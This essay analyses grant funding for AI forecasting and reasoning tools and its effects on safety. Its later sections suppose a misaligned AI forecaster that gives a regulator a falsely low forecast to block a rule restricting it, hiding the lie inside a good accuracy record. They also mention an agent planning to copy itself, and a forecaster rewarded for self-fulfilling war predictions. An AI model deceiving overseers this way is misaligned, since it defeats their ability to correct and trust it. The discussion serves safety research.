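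In 2025 the Future of Life Foundation ran a twelve-week programme for people building tools to improve reasoning and coordination. The foundation wrote in *Fellowship on AI for Human Reasoning* that such work "could be decisive in averting existential risk". A reply to readers on Forethought's newsletter said that several projects had continued, some with the foundation's support, and that further fellowships were uncertain. In 2026 the foundation held a competition for ways of using AI to investigate disputed questions, which it described in *Lab Leaks, Black Holes, and Eggs*.

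EA Funds has also started a Transformative AI Fund, which lists forecasting among the fields that support its main work on AI safety and governance. The smallest awards come from the Cosmos Institute and the free-expression group FIRE. The institute's *AI x Truth-Seeking Grant Winners* announces a second round of them.

| Programme | Total | Size of each award | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving, forecasting and sound reasoning | $8–10 million planned, later reduced | $100,000 to $1 million | Closed February 2026 |
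| Foresight Institute, research and forecasting | Part of $4.5–5.5 million a year for all its areas | $10,000 to over $300,000 | Quarterly deadlines |
| Foresight Institute, coordination and accountability | Not stated | $30,000 to $100,000 | Deadline October 2026 |
| Future of Life Foundation, fellowship | Not stated | $25,000 to $50,000 | July to October 2025 |
| Future of Life Foundation, competition | About $200,000 | $5,000 to $50,000 | Entries due July 2026 |
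| EA Funds, Transformative AI Fund | About $1 million to start, for all its areas | Usually under $150,000 | Open |
| Cosmos Institute and FIRE | Not stated | $1,000 to $10,000 | Two rounds so far |

### What companies will build anyway

Abramovitch says in *Forecasting is Way Overrated, and We Should Stop Funding It* that the market would have paid for forecasting platforms without charitable help. The same objection applies to grants for automated forecasters, which investors now finance and hedge funds buy.

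Finnveden anticipated this in his essay for Forethought, where he asks which projects will still matter after a few years. He gives two ways a project can become obsolete. One is what AI researchers call the bitter lesson, that methods relying on more computing power tend to overtake methods built from human expertise. A developer might spend months programming a forecaster to look up base rates at a particular step, and the next model might then do so unprompted. The other is that companies with far more money may solve the same problem for their own products. He therefore advises against funding work on making AI agents better at long tasks or at using websites, although both would help forecasting.

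Later experience supports his first warning. Many prize-winning bot builders found that their own forecasting techniques made little difference, and the written summaries that helped Gemini models did not help GPT-5.4. A grant could easily fund a scaffold that the next model makes unnecessary.

How quickly this happens is less clear. Astral Codex Ten estimates that general models such as ChatGPT and Claude are about six months behind specialised forecasters, but gives no measurement to support that figure. It expects the general models to match top humans by the end of 2026. Metaculus projected in February that general models with a standard prompt would not overtake its professionals until mid-2027. The best bots were about level with those professionals by spring 2026, so this projection suggests a lag of more than a year.

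Even a short lead could be valuable if it came at the right time. Suppose one decision about AI will matter far more than any other, and is equally likely to come in any month of the next five years. A grant that gives leaders a good tool six months early helps only if the decision comes in those six months, a 1 in 10 chance. If a start-up would have sold them a similar tool a month later, the chance is 1 in 60. A tool that no company would otherwise build could help at any time in the five years.

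Coefficient Giving expected AI to match superforecasters soon, and thought that general models might do so before 2030 without special training. If so, much of the accuracy it offered to pay for would come without its grants. The case for grants is stronger for its other criterion, relevance, and for its second area, sound reasoning. But it expected to fund more projects in forecasting than in sound reasoning, because it had a clearer idea of what it wanted in forecasting.

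Finnveden argues that even projects that become obsolete can be useful, because the people who worked on them will have learned skills that they can apply to later models, and an early demonstration can persuade others to invest. Forecasts made now also start a track record, which is useful because nobody can create one afterwards. A developer in 2030 could run a new system on questions from 2026, but would have to prove that it hadn't seen the answers.

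### What the market leaves out

A hedge fund has a reason to pay for accurate forecasts of next month's oil price, and it can judge their accuracy by its own profits. A buyer who wants an estimate of the chance of an engineered pandemic before 2050 can't judge its accuracy this way. Companies that sell forecasts therefore have less reason to be accurate on the questions that matter most for catastrophic risk.

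The market may undersupply independent testing. FutureSearch, Mantic and Preseen all offer conditional forecasts, according to Astral Codex Ten, but nobody knows how good current systems are at them. The Forecasting Research Institute, which relies on grants, is developing a test. Sellers have little reason to publish tests they might fail, and customers who pay for a test have little reason to share the results with competitors. FutureSearch did develop the backtest Bench to the Future, but a company that sells forecasts has an interest in how such a test turns out.

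Companies also have weak incentives to correct errors that customers don't notice. Coefficient Giving expected them to fix embarrassing mistakes, such as invented court cases, but not necessarily subtle biases. The problem is worse for sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with or flatter its users, because mild flattery can make a product more popular. This argument rests mostly on incentives, but Ming's small experiment gives it some support, because users strongly disliked a model that questioned their reasoning instead of answering them. A company that depends on customer satisfaction would be unlikely to sell that model. The model also didn't make people more accurate, so a funder would have to find a version that works before considering how to distribute it.

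Tests of long-range forecasting need capable models trained only on old data, which companies may not provide. Finnveden suggests training on documents in date order and saving a copy of the model at the end of each period. A developer must choose this method before starting an expensive training run, and will want evidence from smaller runs that it doesn't make the model worse. Charities could pay for the smaller runs. Finnveden warns against funding one related method, training on large amounts of AI-written text, because it would be so useful for improving AI in general that companies will work on it themselves.

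Experiments on how people respond to AI advice are also worth starting early. Researchers can test a future AI system on old questions if they keep later information out of its training, but they can't keep that information from people. So a study of whether AI advice improves people's five-year forecasts has to begin at least five years before anyone needs the result.

The Future of Life Foundation's competition sought investigations that other people could check and extend, whereas most AI research tools make notes for one user. One of its three test cases was the origin of COVID-19. According to the foundation, two debaters had already spent 15 hours arguing about it for $100,000, and six statistical analyses of the same evidence had produced results that differed by 23 orders of magnitude. An official who saw only one of those results could not tell how much it depended on the analyst's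 assumptions. Another case was whether the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator near Geneva, could create a black hole that destroys the Earth. Physicists consider the matter settled, so the task was to show what their confidence rests on and which steps in the reasoning are weakest. An adviser on catastrophic risk would have to do something similar, because there is no base rate for such an event.

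These examples suggest that grants have more effect when they pay for tests, experiments and public evidence than when they pay for another forecasting bot. Rosenberg makes a similar case for his institute in his reply to *Forecasting is Way Overrated, and We Should Stop Funding It*, saying that most of the institute's money has gone to research on AI and to work such as ForecastBench. But even tests can become outdated quickly. Several AI systems matched ForecastBench's human score within about two years of superforecasters setting it.

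### Understanding the world and building technology

A grant that fills a gap in the market is not necessarily good for safety, because some of the things companies don't build would be dangerous. Finnveden suggests distinguishing AI that helps people understand and predict the world from AI that helps them build new technology. He puts forecasting, policy, geopolitical strategy and philosophy in the first group, and programming, robotics, and research on AI or biology in the second. He suspects it is good for understanding to advance faster, because new technologies can cause accidents or help people make weapons, and better understanding could reduce those risks.

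This would be useful to funders only if they can speed up one without the other. He gives four reasons to think they can:

1. Builders usually get faster and clearer feedback. A program either runs or crashes, but a diplomat may never learn whether a different offer would have prevented a war.
2. Precise mathematical models are more useful in building technology.
3. Technology divides more easily into specialised parts, while understanding often requires combining untidy information from many fields.
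4. Political bias distorts questions about society more than questions about engineering.

Finnveden acknowledges exceptions to all four, but if he is right, methods for working with poor feedback and biased sources would help a policy analyst much more than a robotics engineer. A funder should therefore prefer those methods to anything that improves models' general reasoning.

AI research is an awkward case because people who build AI also make forecasts. Bansal and colleagues found that Claude Opus 5.5 correctly predicted whether a proposed change to a machine learning program would raise its score 82% of the time. If half of a laboratory's ideas work, and the model is equally reliable about good and bad ones, then testing only the ideas it predicts will work would raise the success rate from 50% to 82%, which is about 1.6 times as many improvements per experiment. Bansal and colleagues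 did not measure whether this speeds up a real laboratory, and the model was a general-purpose one developed without forecasting grants. But their result is evidence that some forecasting skill is directly useful for building AI.

Funders don't always separate the two either. In a single call, Foresight Institute offered money for forecasting and for open-source "AI scientists" that form hypotheses and design and run experiments. It gave priority to work that reduces existential risk and asked applicants to address possible misuse. But an assistant that speeds up biology research belongs on the building side of Finnveden's distinction, whatever its first users intend.

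### Effects on AI capabilities

Hendrycks and Mazeika had listed progress in "general prediction" as a warning sign that safety research might be making AI more capable. Coefficient Giving addressed the concern in its call. It accepted that its grants might create useful training data or encourage developers to compete for higher benchmark scores, but thought the overall effect was more likely to be good. It pointed to the modest amount of money, the focus on applications rather than on improving the underlying models, and the benefits of making models better calibrated and more transparent. It also said that it had designed the call to avoid encouraging agentic or deceptive abilities. ("Agentic" describes AI that pursues goals by taking actions of its own.)

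These reasons are judgements, and the funder cited no experiment to support them. The first is true, but it could also count against the grants. If $10 million is too little to affect how fast companies improve AI, it may also be too little to affect how well AI reasons about policy, unless the money funds work that companies neglect.

Benchmarks raise a similar difficulty. Coefficient Giving hoped that public scores for truthfulness and consistency would start a "race to the top" among developers, but benchmarks of forecasting accuracy could just as easily start a race to build more capable models. Grant-funded tests can attract leading AI companies' attention. xAI and Google DeepMind have both entered one such test, ForecastBench, although this doesn't show that the benchmark changed how they trained their models.

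The focus on applications is only partly reassuring, because the call also invited proposals for generating forecasting questions for training. Chandak and colleagues showed that training on such questions can make a small model much better at forecasting. The effect on safety depends on whether the improvement spreads to other skills, such as planning. Coefficient Giving included a graph in which models trained with more computing power forecast more accurately. This is evidence that general ability improves forecasting, but it doesn't show whether training in forecasting improves general ability, which is the worry.

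There is a good theoretical reason for the worry. An agent that plans ahead can choose the action a with the highest value of

Σ P(o | do(a)) × U(o),

where the sum is over possible outcomes o, P(o | do(a)) is the chance that the action leads to that outcome, and U(o) is how much the agent wants it. The first factor is a causal forecast. A system that can tell a minister what would follow from a blockade can also tell an AI agent what would follow from copying itself to another computer. A programmer would only have to supply a goal, a list of possible actions and a loop that asks about each one.

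If so, the forecasts that are most useful to officials also help an agent plan the most. A system that predicts oil prices by extending trends is of limited use for planning. In its second criterion, Coefficient Giving favoured forecasts of what would happen under a given policy, and it invited systems that produce full causal models. This makes its aim of avoiding agentic abilities harder to achieve than it may seem.

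The Freeciv tests by Li and colleagues give some indirect evidence. Kimi K3 made better ordinary forecasts than two other advisers but gave worse advice, so better ordinary forecasting does not automatically lead to better planning. But the comparison was small and used existing models, so it doesn't show what happens when developers train one model to forecast better.

A funder could reduce the risk while still supporting causal forecasts by paying for a model of one subject, such as how DNA screening affects the chance of an epidemic, and having specialists check its assumptions. Such a model would help a health ministry but be of little use to an AI agent trying to acquire money or computers. But officials also need answers about problems that no one has modelled yet.

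### Who gets good forecasts first

Preseen's co-founder Veniamin Veselovsky told Hürriyet Daily News that hedge funds are usually the quickest to buy AI forecasts, and that ordinary investors may soon be unable to profit on prediction markets because AI systems will dominate them. He also said he was "a little bit scared" that Russia or China might have better systems. His remarks about buyers draw on his own business, but he was speculating about Russia and China.

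Whether hedge funds or ordinary investors make more money matters little for catastrophic risk. Sales to traders might even help, because the revenue pays for better systems and the trades move market prices that anyone can read. But those prices are of limited use to officials, because people rarely trade on the effects of a safety policy.

Unequal access among governments is more dangerous. For example, a state might be willing to seize a disputed island only if the chance of a military response is below 10%. If its analysts know only that the chance averages 20%, it won't try. But the chance may be 5% in half of all months, when the defender's fleet is far away or its government is distracted, and 35% in the rest. A forecaster that can tell these months apart gives the state an opportunity to attack. If the defender has the same forecasts, it can send ships back before the months when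 an attack is likely.

Finnveden favours wide access for a different reason. If AI companies, governments and opposition parties all get powerful forecasting tools at about the same time, they can check one another. Foresight Institute hopes that open-source tools will prevent power from becoming concentrated. Publishing a scaffold helps, but how well it works depends on the model inside it. Finnveden expects the leading AI companies to have a large advantage because they can use their newest models before anyone else. He suggests setting up forecasting projects inside those companies, or at least in close contact with them. That would help the companies make better decisions but would not reduce their advantage over everyone else.

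Some of the earliest users of these tools may be people trying to reduce catastrophic risk. Astral Codex Ten argues that effective altruists are much easier to interest in forecasts than politicians are, so AI forecasters could soon influence grants for AI safety. The Future of Life Foundation expects to use tools from its own competition, and says good ones could affect how it and others spend millions of dollars a year. Forecasts can inform decisions directly in this case, because the organisation paying for the tool also makes the decision. But the forecasts such funders most need are about AI progress, where both human and AI forecasters have repeatedly been too cautious.

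### Forecasters that mislead their users

A misaligned AI system, meaning one with goals its developers did not intend, could use its forecasts to influence decisions. If a safety rule would restrict the system, for example, it might give a regulator a forecast that the rule would achieve nothing. The better the system's reputation, the more likely the regulator would be to believe the forecast.

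A good average score would not rule this out. A system could answer 999 questions honestly and then put the chance of a disaster at 2% when it believed the chance was 30%. The lie would raise its expected average Brier score over all 1,000 questions by less than 0.0001. Nobody could detect that from its record, especially if the official acted on the forecast and the disaster didn't happen.

Finnveden proposes a test in which researchers make AI advisers as subtly misleading as they can on questions that resolve within a year, then see whether people notice or end up with terrible forecasts. If people are fooled, he says, we should assume that an AI system hiding its goals could mislead us about long-range forecasts too. It could probably also mislead us on short-range questions if it recognised that it was in a rare, high-stakes situation, such as a nuclear crisis.

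The danger of a manipulative forecaster is still mainly an argument, because existing experiments provide only related evidence. In the trial by Schoenegger and colleagues, the deliberately poor assistant had no instructions to push people towards a particular answer. In the experiment that Illingworth describes, having an AI assistant made people much worse at catching another AI's mistakes. This suggests that users may miss deliberate errors, but those mistakes were not meant to deceive anyone. Researchers can measure how easily a manipulative forecaster could fool people.

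Consulting several systems helps only if they are independent. Forecasting companies often use models from the same few developers, so an official who asks three suppliers could get three forecasts that all rely on the same model.

AI systems can also be dangerous when they have knowledge their users can't access. Finnveden points out that a system trained to predict share prices might develop a sophisticated understanding of the world but output only prices. The system could then pursue its own goals using an understanding that its developers couldn't use. He therefore counts research on getting AI systems to reveal what they know as part of AI for epistemics. One approach, called scalable oversight, uses AI to help people check the work of systems more capable than they are. By this reasoning, grants for forecasters that can explain their forecasts in ways people can verify favour safety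 more than grants for accuracy alone. The explanations need to be verifiable because a system could invent a plausible one after choosing its answer.

### Forecasts that make themselves true

A forecaster can also cause harm without any hidden goal, if people's reactions to a forecast make it come true. In a bank run, for example, customers withdraw their money because they trust a prediction that the bank will fail, and the withdrawals cause the failure.

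Suppose two hostile governments both read the same AI forecast of the chance of war this month. If it is below 50%, they keep their troops in barracks, and the true chance of war is 20%. If it is above 50%, both mobilise, and the chance rises to 90%. A forecast of 20% would be correct, and so would a forecast of 90%. The expected Brier scores are

0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16 for the lower forecast, and

0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09 for the higher one.

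The system gets a better score by forecasting 90%, because war is then easier to predict. The Brier score rewards honesty only when the forecast doesn't affect the outcome. Here, developers who rewarded only accuracy would be rewarding a system for making war more likely, and its record would look excellent, with perfect calibration.

The example shows that the incentive is possible, but not how often it would matter. Few forecasts are influential enough to change what they predict, and a system would have to learn that its own forecasts have this effect. It cannot learn this from training on past events, because its predictions cannot change outcomes that have already happened. The incentive appears if developers train a widely read system on the results of its live forecasts.

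Developers could avoid this by using live results to test the system but not to train it. They would still need to choose carefully between versions, because picking the one that scores best on live questions could favour a version whose forecasts influence events. A government could also keep sensitive forecasts confidential to make them less likely to provoke the other side. But secrecy conflicts with giving rivals equal access, which is the main protection against one of them using better forecasts to choose when to attack.
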